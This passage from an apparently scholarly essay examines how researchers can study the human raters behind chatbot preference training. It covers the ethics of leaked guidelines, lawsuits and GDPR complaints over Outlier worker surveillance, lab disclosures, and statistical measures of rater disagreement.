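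That argument applies more strongly to general moral rules than to the other material in a leaked folder. Publishing test questions that are still in use would spoil the tests, and publishing a full list of the signs reviewers look for would help people pass off AI's work as their own. A researcher studying moral interpretation doesn't need the questions or the list.

Leaks can harm the workers a researcher wants to study. Cox saw real ChatGPT prompts but quoted none of them, to protect his sources. Quoting even a rule could identify a source if the vendor had sent slightly different versions to different teams. Asking current raters to confirm the wording also means asking them to break their contracts, so a researcher should start with people who have already chosen to speak and have had legal advice.

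Some leaked files contain workers' personal data. Business Insider (2026) obtained a spreadsheet of occupations for an OpenAI project run by the recruiting company Handshake. It included hundreds of contractors' personal email addresses, and anyone with the link could read it. The contractors gave their addresses to get work, and an unexpected message about a confidential project could frighten them. A researcher who obtains such a list should delete the addresses and recruit some other way, even if she has spent a year looking for participants.

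Consent is also a problem with users' conversations. Some of the people whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. They did not agree to take part in a study, and removing their names may not hide their identities if a prompt describes an unusual illness or family. A researcher can usually replace the prompt with an invented one that raises the same moral question. The company has not consented either, even if it left the file open by mistake. Its objection deserves less weight because it is protecting a policy that affects millions of people, not a private life. It still has a fair claim to keep secret any material that would mainly help its competitors.

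Other scholars need to be able to check how a researcher used a leaked document. Business Insider put both website lists on DocumentCloud, a public archive for journalists' source material, so anyone can compare its story with the files. One is titled "Example Sites You Can Use", which suggests that the permitted list may not have been complete. Surge's safety guidance is harder to check because Surge withdrew it, and anyone who wants to read the text around the passage about "overthinking" would have to ask Inc. for a copy. A researcher who has such a copy could remove personal data and deposit the file in an archive that lets qualified scholars read it under supervision. She could also publish the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that later readers could tell whether anyone had altered the copy.

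## Court records, data access requests and company disclosures

Companies can refuse to help a researcher, but they have to answer a court, and in Europe they are supposed to respond when workers request their own data. They also publish some information about raters, partly by choice and partly because the EU requires it. A researcher will learn more from these records about how companies pay and monitor raters than about how raters decide that an answer is harmful, because wage claims depend on the hours worked and the company's control over the worker, and privacy complaints depend on what data the company collects.

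### What a lawsuit can bring out

In December 2024, a former worker filed a proposed class action against Scale AI in a California state court. According to *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*, the complaint alleges that Scale gets workers through services such as Outlier and wrongly classifies them as independent contractors instead of employees.

Lawyers in a dispute over whether raters are employees have a reason to describe the rating task in detail. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that she is free from its control in doing the work. The workers' lawyers will therefore stress strict instructions, timers and reviewers who send work back, while the company will prefer to describe raters as using their own judgment. An ethnographer wants to know how far raters can decide for themselves what "respectful" means,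 and the two sides have a financial interest in opposite answers.

Some complaints describe work other than rating. In Schuster v. Scale AI, a federal case filed in California in January 2025, Outlier workers alleged that they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support. If true, the allegations show how the work affected them, but little about how they would choose between two answers, because their job was to provoke the model.

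A complaint contains what one side says it can prove. When a company asks a judge to dismiss it, the judge generally assumes that the factual claims are true and considers only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so a decision to let the case proceed doesn't confirm anything about the workplace. Sworn testimony is better evidence, and a guideline or chat log attached as an exhibit is better still, at least for the project it came from. A judge or jury makes findings only after weighing the evidence, and many cases settle before then, usually without the company admitting anything.

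Similar wording in complaints against different vendors may not be independent evidence, because lawyers reuse their own descriptions. Down identifies one law firm, Clarkson, as representing workers in suits against Scale AI and several similar platforms.

The most useful documents usually come out in discovery, when each side can make the other hand over relevant material. Raters could demand the guidelines, reviewers' comments and time logs for their projects. Companies normally ask the judge to keep such documents confidential, and a researcher can then read only what the parties file publicly or she persuades the court to unseal. If a vendor gets the case moved to arbitration, as Mercor has tried to do in Texas, there may be no public record.

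Even a public exhibit would help lawyers settle a legal question without showing an ethnographer how a rater reached her judgment. Suppose a time log shows that a reviewer overturned a rater's choice of answer A in the heart tablets case within ten minutes. The rater's lawyer would use the log to prove that the company controlled her work, and nobody in court would need to ask why she had thought A was better.

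### The DiPLab study of Outlier

DiPLab, a research group that studies platform labor, has combined interviews, documents and legal action in a project on Outlier. Its partners are Reversing.Works, a collective of engineers, and Intérêt à Agir, a French organization that brings public-interest lawsuits. Le Bonniec and Casilli set out the plan in *AI Workers’ rights litigation* in April 2025. The researchers would interview 30 "AI trainers" in 12 EU countries and collect more than 50 internal training documents, along with several complaints workers had filed in California. The engineers would then check what personal data the platform collected and where it sent them, and the lawyers would bring cases based on the results.

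By April 17 the team had done 27 of the interviews and drafted a first report. It also wanted two trainers to become co-researchers, an idea it took from the Data Workers' Inquiry. One of its aims was to hold Outlier's clients responsible for how workers train their models.

DiPLab and Reversing.Works published their report, *Surveillance at Scale*, on October 15, 2026. Carrer (2026) writes in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, an article for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, that the final number of interviews was 35. Most interviewees had university degrees and lived in expensive countries. They earned about €1,200 a month on average, 30% less than the cost of living, although Outlier's recruiting campaigns had promised up to $30 or $40 an hour.

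Outlier releases tasks in batches to many workers at once, and a worker has to click on a task before someone else takes it. The company does not pay for waiting. Interviewees usually had about twenty minutes per task and received half pay if they took longer. Clara, who spent two years on the platform, told IrpiMedia that she rushed through each task because others would otherwise take the next one.

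The time limit could directly affect moral judgment. If a hypothetical task pays €10, a rater who finishes in twenty minutes earns €30 an hour. If she spends five more minutes considering whether the father has a right to refuse his tablets, she receives €5 for 25 minutes of work, or €12 an hour. Few people in her position would think about a hard case for longer than the timer allows. The interviews show that workers felt this pressure, but thirty-five people are too few to show how common it is on a platform with more than 900,000.

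The training documents are probably the best material in the project for studying moral interpretation. *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary that ChatGPT wrote, gives higher figures than the 2025 plan: 94 annotation manuals, interviews in 13 countries, and network data from 11 workers. The study may have grown, but a researcher should check these numbers against the report. DiPLab collected the documents to describe working conditions and data collection. If it shared them, other researchers could check each document's date, author and project, as leaked guidelines also require, and then compare how projects define harm.

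The team intended from the beginning to go to court, so it had a reason to look for violations. It was open about this. Other engineers can repeat its network tests, but the interviews are harder to check.

### Five complaints about tracking and identity checks

Twelve days after the report came out, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained to regulators in four countries. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* links to one complaint each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. In all five, noyb accuses Scale AI of breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each complaint concerns one Outlier worker. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and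 the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

Some evidence of tracking comes from workers' own browsers. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint relies on a May 22 recording of a worker's network traffic, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, the analytics service Fullstory and others. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that Fullstory logged the worker's cursor movements and keyboard input.

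Counts of the trackers vary, probably because they cover different pages and dates. Carrer gives 16, and Reuters found references to as many as 19 in the filings. Ghostery, which keeps a database of web trackers, has seen 39 trackers, including Fullstory, Facebook and TikTok, over many visits to Outlier's site. Ghostery's data independently support the claim that the site has such trackers, but they don't separate the site's public pages from the screens where people work.

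*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that researchers also described activity records that someone could turn into a replay of a work session. Such a replay would contain much of what a fieldworker would observe sitting beside a rater. It could show that the rater scrolled back to answer A, paused for a minute and deleted the first sentence of her explanation, but she would still have to say why. An ethnographer would also find it hard to justify using recordings that workers say they never agreed to.

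The complaints also challenge the identity checks that Persona, a verification company, carries out for Scale. noyb objects that workers must submit to invasive biometric checks to earn money. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* allows the company and its service providers to collect selfies, images of government ID and facial measurements, both at registration and at regular intervals afterward. Outlier's policy lets it keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction. Scale does have a reason to verify identities, since AlgorithmWatch found people trading Outlier accounts.

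Carrer reports that workers' data also went to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but this claim needs more evidence. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, Persona lists both companies as subcontractors for only some of its services, and the list doesn't show whether either company received a particular worker's documents.

Four of the workers had asked for copies of their personal data. noyb says they received no answer.

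On October 28 Scale told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it uses monitoring to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. It also denied selling contributors' data or using it to train customers' models. But Popular AI points out that Scale's own notice bases screen monitoring on the company's "legitimate interests" and expressly not on consent under the GDPR. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are happy to be watched.

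No regulator had found any wrongdoing by November 3, and noyb gave no date for a decision. Earlier cases suggest the wait could be short or very long. Le Bonniec (2024), in *Another Path for AI Regulation*, recounts that Italy's authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and that OpenAI suspended the service there for about a month. By contrast, a complaint about website consent pop-ups began in 2018 and led to a decision in 2022. If this case took that long, most of the rating projects an Outlier worker remembers today would be over before the decision.

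The report, the complaints and much of the news coverage come from the same group of people. Thomas Le Bonniec argued in 2024 that workers should use data protection law collectively, helped plan the Outlier study, and is quoted in noyb's announcement. A researcher should not count them as three independent sources, though the overlap doesn't make the findings wrong.

### What a rater could obtain by asking

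Under the GDPR, a person can demand a copy of the personal data an organization holds about her. The organization normally has one month to reply, and can take two more if the request is complex. It must also explain why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it is kept. If a fully automated decision seriously affects her, such as an algorithm closing her account, she is entitled to meaningful information about how the decision was made.

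In Nowak, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data, but the exam questions were not. By analogy, a rater's choices, her written reasons and a reviewer's comments on her work should count as her personal data, while the client's prompt and the two chatbot answers might not.

But a record that a rater chose response B is useless without the text of both responses. In 2023 the same court held that a company must supply extracts from other documents, or whole documents, when a person needs them to understand their data. A rater could use that ruling to ask for the prompt. The vendor would probably reply that the prompt is a client's trade secret or a stranger's private conversation. The GDPR allows a company to withhold material to protect other people's rights, but not to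 refuse the whole request on those grounds. The table shows how the law would probably apply to each kind of record, though no court has yet applied these rulings to preference rating.

| Record | Could the rater get it? | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices and written reasons | Yes | Her reasons may quote the client's material |
| Scores and reviewers' comments | Probably | The reviewer's identity |
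| Time spent, project dates, payments | Yes | Little |
| The prompt and both answers | Uncertain | Client's secrets, user's privacy |
| Screen captures | If they still exist | Other people's information on the screen |
| Rating guidelines | Probably not | They are not data about her |
| Whether the lab used her ratings | Probably not | The vendor may not know |

Anyone requesting screen captures from Scale would need to act quickly, because the company says it deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. Its notice, dated August 19, provides for an image about once a minute on monitored projects, so a twenty-minute task would leave about 20 images.

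With the rater's help, a researcher could learn something about judgment from the rest of the record. Suppose a reviewer told a rater on March 3 to stop choosing answers that "lecture the user". Before that date she had picked the more cautious answer in 14 of 20 medical comparisons, and afterward in 6 of 20. The change would be good evidence that she adapted to the reviewer, and it wouldn't depend on her memory. If the vendor had blacked out the prompts, though, the researcher couldn't rule out that the later cases were less dangerous. The researcher also couldn't tell whether the rater's own opinion had changed or only the answers she chose.

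The rater's right to receive her data doesn't necessarily allow her to share them. Her NDA could cover any client material in the file, so she might have to remove that material and share only the dates, scores and general comments. She may also need to ask more than one company, because under Outlier's *Privacy Policy* a business partner that set up an account may control the information in it. A lab that holds her ratings only under a code number may reply that it can't identify her.

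A researcher who organizes many requests at once also risks having them refused. People don't normally have to give a reason for wanting their data, but Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice has allowed companies to refuse even a first request as "excessive" in some circumstances. That ruling concerned a so-called "GDPR hopper" and a related claim for damages. Raters who want to see their own scores are in a much stronger position, but a vendor that received a hundred identical letters might still argue that the raters were abusing the right. Each rater should therefore make her own request for data she actually wants.

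People outside the EU can sometimes use the GDPR too, because it covers data that a company handles as part of its European operations, wherever the worker lives. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used it to study moderators in Africa in *Auditing African Content Moderators’ Working Conditions*, which makes their work the closest precedent for a study of raters.

Chatbot users may also have a right to request information. Le Bonniec notes that France's regulator treats annotating personal data as a use of those data, so people can ask about the annotation of their own data. A woman who had written to a chatbot about her father's tablets could ask the company whether anyone had rated the conversation. She might also receive the labels if the company could still link the conversation to her.

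### What labs disclose about their raters

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about training six families of models. Chalkidis searched the documents for answers to ten questions, including who chose the model's objectives, how the company selected and prepared annotators, and what it told them to do when objectives conflict. Some of the answers were in the appendices of 100-page reports.

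The companies mostly disclosed the form of the task, such as comparing two answers, and how they used the results. They disclosed much less about how they selected and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. All of them wanted models to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but they rarely specified which aim should come first. A rater would need to know this to choose between the two answers about the tablets, since A is more helpful to the daughter and B is arguably less harmful to her father.

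Chalkidis also found that recent documents disclose less about how human feedback is collected. OpenAI's documents show this change. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT gives the number of contractors hired (about 40), the results of a survey of their backgrounds, and part of their instructions. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions "human trainers" in a list of data sources. Chalkidis's survey ends with models from August 2025, so it doesn't cover current ones.

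Anthropic's system cards include a short statement on the people it engages through data platforms. The September 2026 card repeats the description of their work from the May 2025 card for Claude 4. In the earlier card, Anthropic also said it would work only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. These statements show that Anthropic has a policy on working conditions, but not what it told workers to count as harmful or whether the work changed in the sixteen months between the two cards.

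The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, tries to make such disclosures comparable by grading developers on 100 indicators. Its 2025 edition covers where newly created human data came from, what instructions the workers received, and how they were paid and protected. Developers earn points for disclosing this information, regardless of what it shows, so a company that disclosed very low pay could score better than one that paid well but did not disclose its pay. The indicator on instructions is the most relevant to moral interpretation, but a good score on it would show only that a company had described its rules, and raters might still understand those rules in different ways.

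### What the EU requires labs to document

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to produce documentation, but not to publish rating guidelines or describe their raters. The form for the public summary of training content lets companies choose whether to mention preference ratings, as Google's and OpenAI's summaries showed.

Developers must also prepare more detailed technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. It must cover where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected them, and what the model is designed to optimize. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act lists labeling procedures in the required documentation. The equivalent list for general-purpose models doesn't include them.

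The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. On its documentation form, developers describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data. A lab could name its vendors, state the number of raters and summarize their guidelines, or write two vague sentences. Researchers would not see either version, because developers send the form to regulators on request and officials must protect trade secrets.

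Le Bonniec argues that the GDPR takes precedence over the AI Act where personal data are involved. If so, a rater in the EU has a stronger claim to see a reviewer's comment on her work than any researcher has to see the rule the reviewer applied.

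## What studies of rater disagreement measure

Disagreement studies measure how far one rater's moral judgment differs from another's, which none of these records does. Researchers have many people rate the same items, then analyze who differs, on what and by how much. They can do this without a vendor's permission by recruiting their own raters or reanalyzing ratings that a company has released. But few have studied raters who face the review and dismissal that vendor workers describe, and a rate of disagreement doesn't explain why raters disagree.

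### Dividing up the variation

Suppose 100 people rate 50 chatbot answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and one of the answers is answer A in the heart tablets case. A common statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + group + rater + remainder

Suppose the overall average score is 50, and people rate answer A 10 points above the average answer. One rater's age group scores everything 5 points above average, and she scores 15 points higher than her age group. The model predicts that she will give answer A an 80, but she gives it a 95.

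Her general strictness may only mean that she uses the scale differently from other people. The remaining 15 points are more interesting to an ethnographer because they could mean that she objects to deceiving a patient in particular, but they could also be a slip. If each person rates each answer only once, the model's remainder includes both moral conviction and random error. To separate them, the researcher has to show her the same answer again, or a close equivalent.

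The researcher also needs each person's ratings, not just the totals. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping every annotator's original labels under a lasting anonymous ID, because different patterns of disagreement among raters can produce the same vote shares. If ten raters split six to four on each of ten moral questions, the same four people may have dissented every time, which would suggest a shared outlook. If the dissenters changed with every question, chance is a better explanation.

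### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find chance agreement, the researcher takes the share of items each rater gave a label, multiplies the two shares, and adds the results for all labels. If both raters pick the first of two answers half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

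The best-known agreement rates for chatbot raters date from 2022. Bai and colleagues reported about 63% at Anthropic, and OpenAI reported about 73% for the labelers who trained InstructGPT. On an evenly split two-way choice, these give:

Anthropic: (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26

OpenAI: (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46

Anthropic's 63% is the rate of agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers, while OpenAI's figures are for agreement among labelers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) wrongly describes the 63% as agreement among Anthropic's annotators and gives 76% for OpenAI. OpenAI's paper gives 72.6% for the labelers it had screened and 77.3% for a second group that had not taken the screening test. Both companies' figures are more than four years old, which is too old to describe current raters.

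Researchers don't necessarily agree with one another more than paid raters do. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, researchers comparing the same summaries agreed 73% of the time, as did labelers. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have made their judgments more alike without making them more accurate.

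A single kappa can also describe groups of raters who disagree in very different ways. Raters will agree 73% of the time if they split 84 to 16 on every question, but also if they are unanimous on 46% of the questions and split evenly on the rest.

Kappa can be very low even when raters rarely disagree, if almost every item gets the same label, as in a safety dataset with few harmful answers. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety and cultural-sensitivity tests for AI models, two native speakers from each country checked every test item. Both answered yes to the yes-or-no checks on more than 90% of items, and kappa fell toward zero although they almost always agreed. If two raters each say yes 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.05. If each said yes half the time, the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

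In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that annotation teams mistake high agreement for accuracy, even though annotators may agree because they all misread an instruction the same way.

### Guidelines that ask for opinions and guidelines that set a rule

What disagreement means depends on the guidelines raters are given. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters are encouraged to give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they are told to apply one view set out in the guidelines. Disagreement is information about what people believe when the guidelines are descriptive, but when they are prescriptive it means that someone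 misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

If a rater picks answer A under descriptive guidelines, the researcher learns that the rater thinks the daughter should get her instructions, but under Surge AI's rule that medical advice is "always prohibited", the same choice is a mistake.

Röttger and his coauthors tested the difference on 60 annotators, who labeled 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions.

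| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The first group agreed about as often as OpenAI's labelers, but its kappa of 0.20 is less than half of theirs because its labels were lopsided. A kappa that low at that level of agreement implies that about four in five of the labels fell in the same category.

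The third group is the most instructive for preference rating. Its members were given a short definition and a prompt that discouraged personal opinion, yet they agreed no more than people who were asked for their opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. People with only a short definition seem to fall back on their own views. A lab that tells raters to choose the "harmless" answer and defines the word in one sentence may be collecting opinions unintentionally.

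The second group's high kappa shows that detailed rules can make people label alike, but not that the rules changed anyone's mind. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan worker who read a post as hateful but expected the client to disagree, would have raised the kappa by choosing the label he thought the client wanted over his own.

Whether a lab should want a high kappa depends on its raters' role. Coyne considers agreement a sensible check on raters who extend the designers' judgments or report facts, but not on raters who represent a divided public.

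### Culture, religion and moral values

Three datasets shaped much of this research. In DICES, released in 2023, large and demographically varied groups of people rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. In D3CODE, from 2024, more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated sentences for offensiveness and answered questions about their moral values. In PRISM, also from 2024, about 1,500 people rated their own conversations with chatbots.

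PRISM has a serious limitation for this purpose because no two participants rated the same conversation. If Brazilians score chatbots lower than Germans do, they may have stricter standards or may have asked harder questions.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that culture was an important factor in ratings even in PRISM and DIVE, general datasets not designed to bring out cultural disagreement. It also cites earlier findings that individual rating habits and moral values predict safety labels better than demographic categories do. A lab may therefore learn less from knowing that a rater is a 40-year-old woman from Manila than from knowing what she thinks about obedience or deception. Few projects collect data on raters' values, because doing so is expensive.

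*That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of public "canceling", somewhat supports this. Its annotators completed a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and purity. Their scores had no statistically significant relationship with gender or age. But the groups were small, with only 20 men, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

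The kind of moral concern an item raises may also affect agreement. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people judged the safety of AI-generated images and commented on their choices. When comments expressed concern about care or purity, harm ratings were higher and agreement was lower. The effects on agreement were statistically significant but tiny (β = 0.04 for each), so these concerns explain very little of the disagreement.

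Two Arabic projects found that annotators disagreed about what suits a culture even when they were chosen to represent it. *FanarGuard* (2025), which describes a filter for Arabic chatbots, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.63 to 0.66 among annotators' scores for cultural alignment and calls this moderate. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examined the 50 answers on which its annotators differed most. They disagreed partly about whether a refusal is an evasion. The same question could divide raters over answer B, which declines to help the daughter hide the tablets.

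Religion has received less attention. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) surveyed 1,125 people from 14 religious categories about whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to everyday ethical questions. Each person rated ten questions, and the researchers compared people by how religious they were. Most of the 343 questions got 32 or 33 ratings, an average of little more than two per religious category, which is too few to compare, say, Muslims and Catholics on a single question. Participants also rated the questions rather than competing answers. A study of preference rating would need to test whether devout raters choose an answer because it mentions God when another answer is otherwise better.

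Professionally trained raters can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers on mental health. The most lenient and the strictest differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a large gap, and the differences ran in consistent directions. The strictest expert saw more potential harm and less therapeutic value, and put more emphasis on cultural context. Three raters are too few to show whether these differences reflect culture, clinical training or temperament, but their consistency makes carelessness an unlikely explanation.

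### Experts against crowdworkers

Labs increasingly hire professionals, so it matters whether professionals choose differently from crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. To avoid breaking ties, Jha mainly studied the 2,885 comparisons on which the members of each group agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time.

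Some of these reversals would happen even if experts and crowdworkers judged in exactly the same way, because two people are a very small sample. If all four raters came from one population that split 84 to 16 on every comparison, the pairs would choose opposite winners in about 7% of the cases where both were unanimous. If the population were instead unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the figure would be about 11%. Jha's 9.2% lies between the two. This calculation leaves out ties and uses the agreement rate of OpenAI's labelers, so it doesn't prove that expertise made no difference. Testing that would require comparing the experts and crowdworkers with randomly formed pairs of raters, and Jha reports no such comparison.

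Jha also found that six AI models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels were used, but estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change place in a list of ten. Averages hide a lot of disagreement over individual answers. A reward model learns from those individual answers, and Jha suspects it would pick up the differences, but tested only AI judges. All three judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

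### Raters who disagree with themselves

People sometimes rate the same thing differently on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't record a preference at all, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion on it. They cite a PRISM participant who rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", an ordinary offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

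For moral judgments, one study used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts found in it had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

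Raters who were more inconsistent than the median gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the rest. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Neither demographics nor ideology predicted who would be inconsistent, so a lab couldn't use either to screen these raters out.

The 18.6% figure is strong evidence that a majority label can depend on which raters a lab keeps, but much weaker evidence that the remaining raters were right. A rater who scores nearly every dangerous prompt 95 or higher has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore also remove raters with moderate views. The study leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

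*PluriHarms* (2026) used only raters in the United States, who worked in English and judged prompts without seeing any answers. In the heart tablets case, they would have rated the daughter's request, which is the same for A and B. The study therefore can't show how often a choice between two answers would change.

A rater's mental state may also affect her choices. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain may come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. They make five predictions and outline a pilot study but report no data from raters. Most of the evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderation.

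Their arithmetic still shows why collecting more ratings wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose strain affects 20% of ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those. That answer's overall share rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, however many ratings the lab buys. If raters also share a workplace, their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. All these numbers are illustrative. Agreement statistics would be a poor way to detect such a bias, since people under the same strain might agree with each other more.

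### Four explanations for one split

Suppose one rater chooses answer A about the tablets and another chooses B. They may have different values, with one caring more about the father's life and the other about his right to decide. They may have read the rule differently. For example, one may think "respectful" refers only to the person in the conversation. One of them may have been careless. Or the item may be ambiguous, because the prompt doesn't make clear how dangerous it is for the father to go without his medicine.

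Other researchers divide the causes differently. Harvey and her coauthors list error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity, while *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups causes under the data, the task and the annotator. The four causes used here have different remedies, and the table shows what a researcher would expect to see from each cause.

| Cause | The same rater sees the item again | The researcher clarifies the rule | The rater explains her choice |
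|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | Usually the same choice | Labels may converge, but opinions stay apart | Same understanding of the rule, different priorities |
| Different readings of the rule | Usually the same choice | Labels converge | Different meanings for the same word |
| Carelessness | Often a different choice | Little change | A reason that doesn't fit the choice |
| Ambiguous item | Either | Little change unless the rule covers the missing fact | Different assumptions about the facts |

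Repeated items are the best test for carelessness, but they can fail to distinguish a tired rater from one with no settled opinion. The dates of the ratings can help tell them apart. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labeled Setswana political text as positive, negative or neutral. They confused negative with neutral throughout the project, which suggests that the language was hard to classify. In later batches, they began confusing all the labels with each other, which the researchers attribute partly to people labeling without much thought.

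An annotator's written reason for a score can show that the score was a mistake. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, a parent asked a chatbot at what age to let a daughter live with her boyfriend, and three annotators scored the answer 1, 1 and 5. The researchers classed this apparent clash of values as an annotator's error, a label they used when a score didn't fit the reason given for it.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two answers before choosing one, including what they skipped and reread. People who read less of an answer did not disagree more, so skipping text isn't good evidence of a careless choice.

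Having raters repeat a task can't show whether they disagree because they hold different values or because they read a rule differently, since both produce stable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test. The researcher has to find out what the word means to that rater.

*COBIAS* (2024), a study of bias tests for language models, had annotators decide whether context was relevant to a statement. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was −0.08, and one of them had said yes 95.8% of the time. Interviews showed that the annotators had different ideas of what counted as context. Two new annotators, who went through a calibration process, reached a kappa of 0.71. Without the interviews, the researchers might have concluded that the question was too subjective to answer consistently.

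*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) offers a cheaper method, in which annotators record the guideline they applied to each item. If two raters choose different answers about the tablets and both cite the rule on respect, they probably disagree about what it means or how it applies. If one cites respect and the other medical safety, they have chosen different rules, and the guidelines may not rank them.

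Annotators can also classify their own disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, they reviewed their differences and marked each one as an error, a subjective disagreement or a pair of answers that could both be right. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because the annotators had interpreted a comment differently. People reviewing their own work may be reluctant to admit carelessness, but they know things about their choices that statistics don't show.

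To isolate values, a researcher would have to rule out the other explanations. She could give raters the missing facts about the father's health, agree with them on a written definition of "respectful", and have them rate the case twice. If the same people still chose A both times and the others still chose B, different values would be the most likely explanation.

### Whether the results apply to vendor workers

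Most participants in disagreement studies risk little by giving an unpopular answer. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used 468 people from the research platform Prolific to judge chatbot answers, with about five people judging each answer. Each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The participants had to pass attention checks, but they weren't trying to keep a job by learning a client's preferences.

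HelpSteer3, an open dataset from NVIDIA, provides a different kind of evidence because its raters came from two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, and were not volunteers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.89, far higher than the Prolific study would suggest.

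Much of the difference could come from what the researchers removed. They collected three to five ratings per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three were still far apart. On a simple two-way choice, at least three of five votes always match, so this procedure would make even five random votes look unanimous. HelpSteer3 used a six-point scale, which weakens the effect, but the procedure still raises measured agreement.

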